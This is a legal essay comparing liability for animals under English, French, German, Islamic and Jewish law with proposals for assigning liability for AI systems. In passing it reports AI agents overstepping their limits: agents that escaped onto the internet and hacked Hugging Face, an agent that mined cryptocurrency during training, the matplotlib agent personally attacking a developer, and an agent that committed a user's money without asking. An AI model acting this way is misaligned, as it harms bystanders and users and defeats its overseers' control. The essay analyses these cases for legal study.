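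The House of Lords rejected this reading by three votes to two in *Mirvahedy v Henley*. Nicholls (2003) accepted that there were policy arguments on both sides. A person who chooses to keep an animal he knows is dangerous in some circumstances should perhaps bear the risk, but the ordinary risks of common animals may be a part of life that everyone must accept unless somebody was negligent. He thought that Parliament had already made this choice, so the court's task was to interpret its words.

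Those words fitted the Henleys' horses well. Horses do not normally smash through fences, but they do when terrified, so bolting is a characteristic they normally show only in particular circumstances. Hobhouse agreed with Nicholls and explained that the law assumes domestic animals are not dangerous. That assumption can be wrong because an individual animal is unusual, or because an ordinary animal is in a situation that makes it dangerous, and he read condition (b) as covering both.

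The main difficulty with this reading is that almost any behaviour is normal in some circumstances, as the trial judge had pointed out, so condition (b) would exclude hardly anything. Nicholls answered with the example of a cow that stumbles and falls on someone. The injury is likely to be severe, but only because cows are heavy, which they always are, so the keeper would not be strictly liable. The example shows that condition (b) has some effect, though not much. It also shows how far the two classes still differ, since the textbook chapter *Animals* says that a keeper would be liable if his elephant stumbled and caused damage.

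Slynn and Scott dissented. Scott thought the only coherent policy was to limit strict liability to harm caused by abnormal characteristics that the keeper knew his animal had. If a tame animal did harm by behaving normally, he thought the victim should have to prove negligence. Most American states take much the same approach.

The majority's reading fits the wording better, but the dissent is closer to the history, because Parliament added condition (b) to protect keepers from strict liability for normal behaviour. The majority applied it to behaviour that was entirely normal for frightened horses. Several judges have since made this point. In 2012 Maurice Kay, in the Court of Appeal, called Scott's view "compelling", although he was bound by the majority's. A bill introduced in 2008 would have narrowed the keeper's liability, and its sponsor told the House of Commons that the ruling had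 upset the balance of the Act (Hansard, 2008). The government consulted on a change in 2009, but Parliament never made one.

### Which circumstances count

Later courts have decided how precisely a claimant must identify the circumstances and how much the keeper must have known about them. The table gives the main results, most of them from Mulheron's account.

| What happened | Keeper strictly liable? | Reason |
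|---|---|---|
| A quiet horse with no record of rearing reared and fell on its rider (2007) | Yes | Horses rear if they don't want to go forward and the rider cannot handle them, and the keepers knew this |
| A ridden horse moved from the verge into a slowly passing car (2006) | No | Its weight was normal at all times, and nothing had frightened it |
| A horse bucked as it began to canter (2008) | No | Nobody gave evidence that horses in general do this |
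| A cow separated from her calf climbed a gate and jumped a 12-foot cattle grid (2008) | No | The farmer did not know that this cow, or cows in general, could react like this |
| Cows with calves attacked a woman walking her dog (2009) | Yes | The farmer knew that cows with calves can be aggressive towards dogs |
| Something frightened a steer, which jumped a fence and ran onto a main road (2018) | Yes | Fright was a particular circumstance |

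The case of the quiet horse, *Welsh v Stokes and Another*, took English law furthest from the old scienter rule. Keepers can now be liable for an animal that has never misbehaved if they know how its species behaves in the circumstances. The New York carpenter lost with a similar argument when he asked the court to infer danger from the habits of breeding bulls. In England, that kind of knowledge can make a keeper strictly liable.

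In *Ford v Seymour-Williams*, the Court of Appeal set a limit on liability for harm by animals. Lisa Ford, a groom, was riding a horse called Tommy at a hunt meeting in 2018 when he stopped, refused to go on, reared and fell on her, causing multiple pelvic fractures. Tommy died a few minutes later, and the trial judge found that he had probably reared because of a sudden heart or circulatory failure. Tommy had reared before and had once thrown Ford. Her employer accepted that he would have been liable if Tommy had reared out of disobedience.

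Ford argued that her employer only needed to know that horses sometimes rear, but Carr held that the keeper must know of the particular circumstance that produced the behaviour. Even the experts had never known a horse to rear because of a catastrophic internal injury. Tommy's record was therefore irrelevant, much as a history of goring on Sabbaths was irrelevant to a goring on a weekday. The trial judge gave the example of a stag that is dangerous in the rutting season. Its keeper can take precautions then, but has no reason to expect an attack at another time of year.

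Ford's lawyer objected that, on this approach, the more a victim finds out about the cause of an accident, the harder it becomes to win. Carr replied that each case depends on its evidence, and that a claimant who produces too little can also lose. That reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Nobody discovered what had frightened the Henleys' horses, and the courts accepted "fear" as the circumstance. If nobody had worked out why Tommy was in distress, Ford might have persuaded a court to accept pain or panic as the circumstance, and keepers may well know that horses rear in pain. A keeper's liability can therefore depend on how generally the court describes the circumstance.

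### Defences

Section 5 provides defences for both kinds of animal. Under section 5(1), the keeper is not liable if the damage was wholly the victim's fault. An experienced rider lost his claim on this ground after he rode too close behind an agitated horse at a competition and it kicked him, breaking his leg. If the victim was only partly at fault, the court can reduce the damages.

Section 5(2) protects the keeper if the victim voluntarily accepted the risk, meaning that they fully appreciated it and went ahead. A barmaid entered a locked London scrapyard one night with a friend of its owner, although she knew that an Alsatian roamed there and the gate had a large warning notice. The dog attacked her, and her claim failed. The owner of Sebastian, the horse that feared farm machinery, had not told Shirley Flack about his fear when Flack began to exercise him. A tractor approached, the horse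 bolted, and Flack died of her injuries. The owner was liable because Flack had not known of the specific risk, so the defence failed.

The law does not treat employees as voluntarily accepting the ordinary risks of their jobs. A zoo that encouraged its keepers to bond with its tigers therefore could not use voluntary acceptance of risk as a defence after a tiger killed a keeper.

Under section 5(3), the keeper isn't liable to a trespasser if the animal was not kept there to protect people or property, or if keeping it there for that purpose was reasonable. The scrapyard owner succeeded on this ground too. Since then, the Guard Dogs Act 1975 has required warning signs and, unless the dog is secured, a handler who can control it. Mulheron thinks a keeper who fails to put up the signs could lose the defence of accepted risk.

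### Why tigers and dogs have different rules

*The House of Lords and the Animals Act* (2003), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, suggests that strict liability is fair when the keeper is much better able to control the risk than the victim is. This is true of exotic animals, because the public knows little about them, whereas most people have some idea how to behave around a dog.

Economists add that strict liability affects whether people keep a dangerous animal at all. Steven Shavell set out the general argument in 1980. Under negligence, people who take reasonable care don't pay for the harm that still occurs, so they have no reason to count it. Suppose a tiger is worth 1,000 a year to its owner but, even in a good cage, is expected to cause 3,000 a year in harm to other people. Under negligence, a careful owner pays nothing and keeps the tiger, for a net social loss of 2,000 a year.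 Under strict liability, he expects to pay 3,000, so he gives it up. The American judge Richard Posner used the example of a tiger to make the same point about abnormally dangerous activities.

The result is different for an ordinary dog. If it is also worth 1,000 a year but its expected harm is only 20, its owner will keep it under either rule. Strict liability would move the 20 from victims to owners, but it would also bring more claims, and each one costs money to settle. If the dog turns out to be a biter and its expected harm rises to 1,500, the result is the same as for the tiger. The Law Commission used similar reasoning in 1967, when it said that someone who knowingly keeps a savage Alsatian creates a special risk, just as the keeper of a tiger does. It added that a victim has less chance of avoiding the dog than the tiger, because the dog looks harmless.

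This explains why a dangerous dog should fall under the stricter rule, but not why its owner's knowledge should decide the matter. Halligan's objection to New York's old rule also applies here, since an owner who is liable only for dangers he knows about may be better off not looking for them. Negligence claims reduce this problem in New York, because a careless owner can be liable without knowing of any dangerous propensity.

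In England, the knowledge condition can also favour beginners over experts, as Scott pointed out in his dissent. An experienced keeper knows many of the situations in which a horse may panic, and he can be strictly liable for harm in any of them. Ford's employer had kept horses for years but had never known one to rear because its heart was failing, so he owed her nothing. If he had seen it happen once before, he would probably have had to pay.

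## Proposals to judge AI systems by animal rules, and objections to them

The idea of judging intelligent machines by animal rules owes much to a 2009 robotics conference paper by Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu. They proposed that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for supervising it negligently, as the owner of a domestic animal is. The philosopher John Danaher illustrates the reasoning in *Are robots like animals?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019) with a horse that slips its owner's grip and runs wild through a farmers' market. Even the best trainer cannot control a horse at every moment, but that does not free the owner from liability. By the same reasoning, a robot's maker should not escape liability just because its best programmers cannot predict everything the robot will do.

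This rule is more lenient to owners than many animal rules, because the victim has to show that the owner was careless. Someone harmed by a dog in France does not have to show this. Kelley, Schaerer and colleagues (2010), in *Liability in Robotics*, put more weight on the difference between dangerous robots and safe ones. They compared dangerous robots with dangerous dogs and suggested that bans or restrictions might be suitable for such robots.

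### Whether design makes a difference

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argued in 2018 that comparing robots to animals is misleading. In their view, engineers completely understand a robot's circuits, and programmers wrote its instructions. Even a machine that learns depends on people to set it up and train it, whereas a dog's owner can only train an animal that nature supplied. They agree that the people behind a robot should not escape liability, but they would apply negligence and strict liability because robots are manufactured products with some unpredictability.

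Danaher doubts most of this. Breeders have shaped domestic animals for many generations, so a sheepdog isn't simply natural. A team that builds a robot from ready-made parts and software may not understand all of it, and some of the software is opaque to everyone. Understanding a creature also doesn't make anyone responsible for it. Biologists have mapped the genome and nerve connections of the worm *C. elegans*, but nobody thinks they are responsible for what it does.

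The claim that makers fully understand their systems is even harder to defend for current AI models, because the makers cannot predict the models' behaviour by reading the code. *A realistic look at the AI myth*, from SATW, a Swiss academy of engineering, compares a Labrador with a robot dog that injures a jogger. It recommends attributing responsibility for both on the same principles, because the neural networks in both are opaque.

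Johnson and Verdicchio are right that, unlike a dog's keeper, an AI developer makes the thing that causes the harm. That is a good reason to hold the developer to a rule at least as strict as the keeper's, and to consider whether parties other than the system's user should be liable. It does not show that the rules about unpredictable behaviour are useless.

Danaher also considers how much control the law should require. The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by radio, through electrodes he had implanted in its brain. We don't require farmers to do this to their cattle, and Danaher suspects the main reason is that it would be cruel. If AI systems have no moral status, controlling them that closely would not be cruel. The law could then require more control from developers, who can retrain a model or switch it off, than from farmers.

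### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Weinstock has been comparing autonomous systems with dogs in his Harvard teaching for about eight years, starting with self-driving cars. He now works on what he calls the Canine Agentic Framework with Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, and Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at the university's Berkman Klein Center. According to Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026), they assess an AI system on two measures, how dangerous it is and how domesticated it is. An agent with access to money, for example, is much more dangerous than one without. Domesticity covers both whether someone answers for the system and how far that person can control it.

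These measures produce four classes. The examples in the table come from Farrar and from Weinstock's interview with the Harvard Gazette.

| Class | Danger | Does an owner answer for it? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | An Air Canada chatbot that offered a discount the airline did not want to honour; New York City's MyCity chatbot |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | Military systems; software that ranks emergency patients; self-driving cars |
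| Fox | Low | No | The matplotlib agent; an open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet; a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

One framework compares AI systems to animals, drawing on medieval English law, under which people tolerated foxes but set out to eliminate wolves. If a system is like a Pomeranian, its owner corrects its mistakes and compensates anyone it harms. Systems like pit bulls need closer regulation, but they also have owners who can be sued. Society mostly tolerates systems like foxes, although the creator of an open model could be liable for deliberately sharing a malicious one or for extreme carelessness.

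Weinstock says many people struggle to accept that an AI system could be like a wolf, because lawyers expect to trace every agent back to a person. He replies that a task may pass through thousands of layers of agents, until nobody can connect the harm to anyone's decision. Zittrain also describes agents that people "set and forget", which keep running after their task has ended. Weinstock compares these to stray dogs.

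A system's class can depend more on what people find out than on how the system behaves. The matplotlib agent belonged in the fox class while nobody claimed it. If its anonymous operator identified themselves, it would move to the Pomeranian class, even if its code stayed the same.

Domesticity also combines being under control with having a known owner, and an AI system can have one without the other. Farrar presents the July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked the platform Hugging Face, as one version of the wolf scenario. The agents were out of control, but everyone knew whose they were. French law, which holds a keeper liable even after an escape, is a better model for such cases than the Roman rule on escaped bears, which would reward a company for losing control completely by ending its liability.

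The danger measure also doesn't capture how often a system repeats a mistake. The MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. One such answer does little damage, but unlike a small dog, which can bite only one person at a time, a chatbot may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks.

The framework's most important omission for liability is that neither measure covers what the owner knew. It would class a hospital's triage software as a pit bull whether or not the hospital had already seen it misjudge patients twice, whereas most of the rules on dogs and oxen would treat the two owners differently. The framework is useful for sorting systems, but a court would need a further rule to decide a lawsuit between a victim and an identified owner.

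### Tigers and dangerous species

Solove (2026), a law professor, thinks American law deals with tigers more sanely than with AI. If a tiger escapes and mauls someone, he writes in *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King*, its keeper is strictly liable and nobody blames the tiger. But when AI systems "escaped" and attacked other computers, he saw commentators marvel at how powerful AI had become. He asked instead why companies are allowed to run such risks with hardly any controls.

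Danaher also recommends the animal comparison as a reply to the claim that a manufacturer should not pay for harm its robot caused by acting autonomously. Anyone who makes this claim has to explain why the owner of a horse pays for harm the horse causes. The comparison works well against the claim whichever animal one picks.

A tiger's keeper is liable for the harm it does whether or not he knew it was dangerous. If courts treated every AI model as a tiger, a developer would be equally liable whether its evaluations had revealed a dangerous disposition or found nothing wrong. Solove's rule would protect the first victim, who may recover nothing under a rule that requires the developer to have known of the danger. It would also cover a great many harmless systems. Many of these are more like Burma's working elephants, which judges there exempted from strict liability, than like an animal kept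 for show.

Solove also discusses whether people should be allowed to keep the animal at all. Congress has banned private ownership of tigers outside accredited zoos, with an exception for existing owners. He quotes a stock market filing in which the AI developer Anthropic warns that even the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This weakens a common argument for strict liability, that the person who creates a danger can insure against it. Liability also deters a company less if the company cannot pay for the disaster, so the filing supports regulation more directly than it supports any rule about compensation.

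In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) suggests adapting England's Animals Act 1971 to AI agents. Krook compares releasing an agent to letting a wild animal loose, with the user as the agent's keeper. An agent could count as a dangerous species if it had known criminal features, lacked safeguards, or ran on an open model that had not been red-teamed (tested by people trying to make it misbehave). A user who knew of the danger and lost control of the agent would be strictly liable for the harm.

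Unlike the Act, Krook's rule requires knowledge even for a dangerous species. His example of a dangerous species is a dog known to have attacked people near a farm. His rule is close to the one the Law Commission proposed in 1967 for tame animals known to be dangerous.

Krook admits that some users would escape liability under the knowledge requirement. If an agent has never behaved dangerously before, its user doesn't know of the danger and is not liable. If an agent misbehaves only sporadically, its users may never get enough warning. He expects fewer such cases as the risks become common knowledge. A user who picks an agent without safeguards may also know enough from that fact alone to meet the requirement.

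A bigger difficulty is that Krook treats the user as the keeper. He mentions internal testing, red-teaming and audits as ways to show that a developer knew its product could commit crimes, but most users never see those results. His animal rule would therefore depend on what users know, which is usually little. He would make developers strictly liable, separately, for large-scale harm to society, and compares them with chemical manufacturers whose products get into rivers. Since he is writing mainly about criminal law, he would also be using a compensation rule to help decide who has committed an offence. That needs a stronger justification, because people can't insure against a conviction as they can against damages.

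### The German argument about analogy

Section 833 of the German Civil Code makes the keeper of a pet strictly liable, and German lawyers have debated whether judges could apply it to AI by analogy. Forster and Rieder (2021) explain in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte* that it is hard to show fault in a user who cannot influence or control an autonomous robot. A rule that does not require fault would avoid this problem.

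They conclude that judges cannot extend the section in this way. German law normally requires fault, and courts leave it to parliament to create exceptions such as strict liability. The Reichsgericht, Germany's highest civil court until 1945, refused such analogies for this reason, as has the Bundesgerichtshof. Leading commentators, including Gerhard Wagner and Christian Förster, agree. In the kennel case, the Bundesgerichtshof also refused to apply a defence from one strict liability statute to claims under another.

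Some writers disagree. Johannes Hager would allow an analogy with a particular strict liability rule. Herbert Zech thought in 2019 that an analogy with section 833 was possible, but rejected it because private users have too little control over AI and because the section gives keepers of working animals a defence. Applied to AI, that defence could excuse a careful company that used a robot in its business, but not a family with the same robot at home. Parliament may have had good reasons to favour farmers over pet owners, but those reasons hardly apply to robots.

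Most of these objections concern what judges may do. Parliament could still use section 833 as a model for a new statute. Peter Bräutigam, Thomas Klindt and Olaf Sosnitza have supported this idea, while Georg Borges and Malte Grützmacher have opposed it. A new statute could leave out the defence for working animals and name the developer as keeper, which would answer much of Zech's criticism.

Mayrhofer, another German scholar, has compared human, animal and technical agents. The choice of comparison matters in German law because an employer can escape liability for a worker's act by proving that he chose and supervised the worker carefully, whereas a pet's keeper has no such defence. Someone suing over harm by a household robot would therefore usually do better under the rule for pets than under the rule for workers.

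### Beast, tool or dependant in Islamic and Jewish law

In Islamic law, a victim would often do better if the AI system were treated as a tool. *Liability for Errors Resulting from Artificial Intelligence* (Farhan, 2025), an article by a mufti of Jordan's fatwa department published on its website but not a formal fatwa, begins with two classical cases. If one man throws another from a height and a third man cuts the victim in two with a sword as he falls, the swordsman is liable. But if a man throws another into deep water and a whale swallows the victim, the thrower is liable, because a whale has no legal capacity. Farhan compares the machine to the whale.

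Farhan also cites the maxim about the dumb beast, with its exception for harm that a person such as a rider brings about. He bases compensation on a provision of the Jordanian Civil Code that requires anyone who causes harm to make it good, even if he lacks discernment. Farhan concludes that the operator or programmer must pay and that the machine is a "mere tool".

The whale example only partly supports this conclusion. The man who threw the victim into the water had already done something terrible, whereas the operator of a self-driving car may have done nothing wrong. A careful operator would normally owe nothing if the car is like an unattended animal, but would have to pay if it is a tool in his hand, because he would then have caused the harm directly. The result therefore depends on calling the machine a tool, but Farhan says earlier in the same article that a robot is not a mere tool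 in the usual sense, because its makers have enabled it to make some decisions.

Farhan also uses the Air Canada case, in which the airline argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Weinstock likens the chatbot to a Pomeranian and Farhan treats it as a tool, but both would hold the airline liable. The classification matters much more when nobody controlled the system and nobody was careless.

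Omoola (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Tortious Liability*, follows the animal rules more closely. He uses *qiyas*, legal reasoning that extends an established ruling to a new case where the same reason applies. He classes military drones with dangerous animals, and self-driving cars and care robots with domestic ones. He applies the rule about owners whom a local resident has warned to the dangerous group, and the rule that whoever is in charge of the animal is liable to the domestic group.

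Omoola classifies machines mainly by their purpose, so a two-tonne car falls in the same class as a sheep because both serve civilian needs. He does not say clearly who pays when an empty car hits a pedestrian. If the car counts as an unattended animal, a careful owner would owe nothing. Omoola suggests requiring buyers to take out *takaful*, a form of mutual insurance, which would help victims in such cases.

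A study from Al-Azhar University in Egypt, *Liability for Harm Resulting from the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, compares AI with animals and with people who are legally dependent on others. For now, it classes AI systems as tools without legal capacity. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and operators can be liable if the victim proves actual damage and the other elements of liability. The study finds nothing in Islamic jurisprudence to prevent a future law from giving AI limited legal capacity or its own funds.

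Forster and Rieder discuss a similar status in Germany, under which a robot would pay victims from compulsory insurance or a fund its producer and operator had paid into. Weinstock also thinks AI may one day need something like incorporation, so that victims could sue it. But under such a status, victims would receive only what people had paid into the fund, so someone would still have to decide who contributes and how much.

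Jewish law has the most detailed rules about animals that have caused harm before, but at least one rabbi, Finkel, will not apply them to machines. Asked whether the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner was liable after it hit a parakeet's cage and injured the bird, Finkel answered that, according to Maimonides, liability for animals covers only living creatures. He looked instead to the rules on fire, under which a person who leaves an object where the wind is likely to carry it into something can be liable for the damage. These rules suit a vacuum cleaner that someone has left running, since the danger was there when he walked away, but they seem less suitable for an AI agent that behaves well for months and then attacks a stranger's reputation.

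### Instructions and copies

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, gives a reason to reject the comparison between AI systems and animals. An animal has purposes of its own, but users, manufacturers and hackers can all change the instructions an AI system runs on, so in her view it lacks an animal's genuine independence.

However, the animal rules already deal with outside direction, as in the German example of the obedient carriage horses and the Islamic rule on people who prick a horse. By the same reasoning, a criminal who tricks a model into helping with a robbery should answer for the robbery, and the keeper's liability should cover only what the system did without such direction.

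Krook's examples show that a system can follow an instruction and still act on its own. He imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns to find that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. He also describes a real agent at Alibaba that started mining cryptocurrency during training, which nobody had asked for and the task did not require. In both cases a person set the goal and the agent acted in a harmful way the person had not chosen, much as a horse might trample someone on the way to a destination its rider picked.

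A better objection is that an AI system can have many copies, while a record of goring belongs to one ox. Krook considers the effects of punishing AI agents themselves. If the law punished a single copy, the user could open a new chat and start again. If it punished the whole model, it would also penalise copies that had done nothing wrong. Making the keeper liable avoids this problem, because the keeper pays and nobody has to decide which copy deserves punishment.

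A record of past behaviour can be more informative for an AI model than for a dog, because copies of a model share the same training. What one copy does is evidence of what the others may do in the same circumstances, whereas we learn little about other Labradors when one bites a child. In some cases, English courts already accept knowledge of how a species behaves in place of knowledge of the individual animal's history, and that approach suits AI models better. The evidence is weaker if deployers have given the copies different instructions and tools, as the matplotlib agent's operator did with its character file.

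Copies also make it harder to find anyone to sue. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent that doesn't carry something identifying its owner, as a dog's collar does. Krook objects that a user can create a new agent with a new identifier. He sees more promise in a proposal to tie each agent's actions to a human with a unique identity, and to group one person's agents into a kind of corporation that could be fined or bankrupted.

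### The law of employers and agents

Lior would replace the animal comparison with *respondeat superior*, the rule that an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. She sees an AI system as an agent that cannot pay damages, so the person it acts for must pay. That person can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system, while victims can usually do little to protect themselves. She regards an animal and its keeper as one case of this relationship between an agent and the person it acts for.

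She also finds it arbitrary to divide AI systems into wild and tame, though some cases, such as autonomous weapons, are easy. Programmers have trained every AI system to serve some human purpose, so in a sense all of them are domesticated, and even one that looks harmless may be highly unpredictable. She doubts that courts could find a "vicious propensity" in a system whose decisions nobody can explain. This last doubt goes too far, because the victim of a dog bite can rely on a record of what the dog did, without explaining its reasoning.

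Lior also argues that the distinction between wild and tame animals adds nothing, since she expects both rules to lead to strict liability. But the keeper of a tame animal is strictly liable only after learning that it is dangerous, so the two rules would give different results for the first victim of an AI system that had always behaved well.

The law of employers' liability also has a gap, because it requires the worker to have committed a legal wrong, and an AI system cannot commit one. Courts could fill the gap by asking whether a human worker who did the same thing would have been at fault. This test would work reasonably well for an agent that publishes lies about someone, but less well for a system whose mistakes are unlike any a person would make. Lior also recognises that it may be hard to identify the person an AI system acts for, or to choose between several candidates.

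Her approach would still help the people whom a knowledge rule leaves out. An employer is liable for a worker's first careless act even if the worker had a perfect record. Likewise, the first person an AI agent harmed could recover damages regardless of what the developer had learned from its evaluations.

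## Who would count as the keeper of an AI system

Judges need to identify who is liable, whether they apply the rules on employers or the rules on animals to AI systems. A dog's keeper is usually easy to identify, but several people and companies may each control part of an AI system.

*Rapport allemand* (Lehmann and Mayrhofer, 2025), a report on German law, works from a list of six possible defendants: developers, manufacturers, operators, users, owners and suppliers of data. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) also distinguishes the company that supplies a model from the company that builds an agent on it. Four roles matter most for custody: the developer, the deployer, the user who gives the system its tasks, and the host that operates the computers it runs on. One person can fill several of these roles.

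The European Union's AI Act does not count someone as a deployer if they use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so the operator of the matplotlib agent may not be a deployer. Animal law has no such exception, since it covers family pets as well as working animals.

Each party's control depends on how the deployer gets the model. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds), and customers use the model over the internet. A customer may instead run a licensed copy on its own machines. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and other people often fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples).

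| Means of control | Hosted model | Licensed copy on the customer's machines | Fine-tuned open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Developer | Developer, then whoever fine-tuned it |
| Weights | Developer | Customer holds a copy | Anyone who downloads them |
| Updates | Developer, sometimes without notice | Developer offers them, customer installs them | Deployer |
| Instructions | Developer, deployer and user | Mainly deployer and user | Deployer and user |
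| Permissions | Deployer and user | Deployer and user | Deployer and user |
| Monitoring | Developer and deployer | Deployer | Deployer, if anyone |
| Shutdown | Developer, deployer or host | Deployer | Deployer or host, one copy at a time |

### Custody of structure and custody of behaviour

French judges faced a similar problem with gas cylinders and bottles. They identify the keeper by use, direction and control, a test that Delebecque's *La responsabilité du fait des choses* traces to a 1941 decision. The test works badly for a sealed cylinder because the person carrying it cannot see or change what is inside.

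In the leading case, a carrier was delivering cylinders of compressed oxygen for the company L'Oxygène liquide when one exploded and caused injuries. An appeal court held that custody had passed to the carrier. In 1956 the Cour de cassation quashed that decision because the judges should have asked whether the carrier could supervise and control every part of the cylinder. Legal scholars, including Berthold Goldman in the 1940s, had already proposed dividing custody in two, so that the keeper of a thing's behaviour is liable for harm caused by how people handle it and the keeper of its structure is liable for harm caused by its internal defects.

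The Supreme Court of Louisiana's *Ross v. La Coste De Monterville* (1987) describes two later French cases. In the first, from 1965, a motorist left his car and keys with a parking garage, and an attendant drove the car into another one. The motorist was not liable, because custody had passed to the garage. The commentator Esmein added that the garage would not have been liable for a defect in the car, since liability falls on the person who could have prevented the accident by prudence and skill. In the second, from 1971, a bottle of lemonade exploded in a child's hands. The brewery that filled the bottle was liable without fault, because it had controlled the filling and nobody who had the bottle afterwards could have tested it.

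French courts apply this distinction only to things that have both a dangerous energy of their own and an internal defect, according to a 2004 note on the Cour de cassation's *Dame Pouyanne v. Société anonyme Volcker* (1981). They accepted it for a bottle of fizzy water in 1975 but refused it for cigarettes in 2003. If nobody can establish the cause of an accident, the courts presume an internal defect, so the keeper of the structure is liable unless he proves otherwise. This presumption helped Pouyanne, a shop employee who was the only witness when a cider bottle exploded. Some French writers think the distinction has been obsolete since 1998, when a statute gave victims a separate claim for defective products.

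Before turning to AI, a book from Éditions ENI argues that the designer of a thing with a dynamism of its own can be liable as keeper of its structure, instead of the owner or final user. For an AI system, the developer would then be keeper of the structure, because it trained the weights, and the deployer would be keeper of the behaviour, because it sets the instructions and permissions.

Métais (2024), in *Vers une responsabilité civile « présumée » ?*, reports a different proposal, under which the hardware maker has custody of the physical structure and the software developer of the behaviour. That might suit a robot built by two companies, but it gives the deployer no custody, and Métais points out that it does not cover AI without a body. It also does not account for the reason for the oxygen decision, which was that the carrier could not see into the cylinder. A deployer likewise cannot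 see what training has put into the weights.

Either version might require a statute. Belgium's rule on defective things covers only tangible things (Thiry, *La responsabilité du fait des choses au sens large*). A French court would have to accept that software has a dangerous energy of its own and that a bad disposition is a defect.

It is also harder to separate structure from behaviour in a model than in a bottle. The matplotlib agent's character file contained an instruction not to back down when it was right. The model's developer could blame the file, and the agent's operator could blame the model's reaction to it. An expert could test this by giving several models the same file and putting them in the same situation. If only one model attacks the person who rejected its code, the fault probably lies in that model's training. If most of them do, the file is more likely to be the cause.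 If the tests are inconclusive, the developer would have to pay under the French presumption.

The presumption is less fair to an AI developer than to a brewery, because a deployer can test a model before using it, though not in every situation that will arise. Gabison and Xian draw on two American rules about human agents that apply to this kind of checking. Someone who chooses an agent without reasonable checks can be liable for negligent selection, and someone who fails to monitor the agent can be liable for negligent supervision. A deployer could be liable on either ground even if the developer has custody of the structure.

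### Agents that choose their own methods

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) divides liability according to how the user and the agent interacted. If a person directs every step, the system is a tool and the ordinary rules on defective products apply. More often, the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and a person acts on it. Yao calls both collaborative planning. In "autonomous drift", the agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it.

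In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao compares Heyneman to a client who hires an independent contractor, because he chose the goal but not the method. Such a client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Liability would fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent make large commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent authority to sign contracts, he might share the blame.

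When an agent drifts towards a goal of its own, Yao applies the rule that an employer is not liable when an employee abandons the job for purposes of their own. The user would not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a design defect. To tell drift from a badly chosen method, a court would check the agent's log for a chain of steps connecting the user's goal to the harmful act. It would also check whether the act was within the agent's permissions and whether the agent took a high-risk step without asking. On this approach, the matplotlib agent began by doing delegated work and drifted when it responded to a rejection with a personal attack. The operator's share of liability would depend on how much autonomy they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs.

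Yao's treatment of drift reverses the usual animal rule. A keeper's liability matters most when the animal does something the keeper never chose. In England, the Henleys were liable for their stampeding horses, although nobody wanted the horses to run. If a user's liability ends when an AI system does something the user never chose, the user has less reason to watch for such behavior. That may be acceptable for a consumer who buys a finished product and can change little about it. It is less suitable for the matplotlib operator, who assembled an agent from free software and left it running for days.

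Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes five levels of autonomy for agents. At the two lowest levels, liability stays largely with the user. At levels three and four, it begins to move to developers and the companies that integrate their models, and at level five they bear most of it. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that if liability depends on control, operators may give their agents more autonomy to escape it. Under Interface's scheme, the victim would still have someone to sue, but a deployer could shift liability to the developer by choosing the most autonomous setting.

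A court could avoid this by treating the decision to give an AI system autonomy as a use of control, much as the Shafi'i jurists treated a rider's decision to bring his horse among people.

### Three allocations compared

Suppose an importer tells its AI agent to find warehouse space. The agent finds none for sale, so it breaks into a stranger's booking system and causes 100,000 in damage. The importer can pay only 20,000.

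If only the developer is liable, someone harmed by a hosted model is well protected, because the developer can watch for break-ins, retrain the model for every customer at once, and probably pay damages. But the importer, which may have given the agent its passwords and turned off requests for confirmation, would have no reason to be more careful next time. The case for holding the developer liable is weaker if the importer runs a licensed copy, because the developer can't see what the agent is doing or make the importer install a fix. It is weakest for a fine-tuned open-weight model, because somebody else may have trained away the model's tendency to refuse to break into computers.

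Making only the deployer liable is simple. German law does something similar with driverless cars. Lehmann and Mayrhofer explain that the keeper remains strictly liable, although no driver is left to share the blame. This works for cars because their keepers must carry insurance. An uninsured importer would leave the victim 80,000 short, and the developer of a hosted model would pay nothing for a tendency that only it could correct. The rule is easier to defend when the importer runs the model itself and controls both the logs and the off switch. If the importer also fine-tuned the model, it controls almost everything except the original training.

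In 1960 the French scholar André Tunc proposed a third arrangement for divided custody, in which the keeper of the structure and the keeper of the behaviour would each owe the victim the full amount. Whoever paid could recover from the other by proving that the accident was due solely to a defect or solely to how someone used the thing. The victim in the example could collect all 100,000 from the developer, which would then bear the risk that the importer could not reimburse it. Britain reaches a similar result for self-driving cars through insurance. The insurer compensates the victim promptly and then claims the money back from whoever was responsible, according to Interface.

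Joint liability works best for a hosted model, because both parties have real control and records. When the importer runs its own copy, it holds nearly all the evidence. Under the French presumption of a defect, the importer would then benefit from losing the logs, because the developer would have to pay for an unexplained accident. Yao argues that missing or selective logs should count against whoever controlled the logging.

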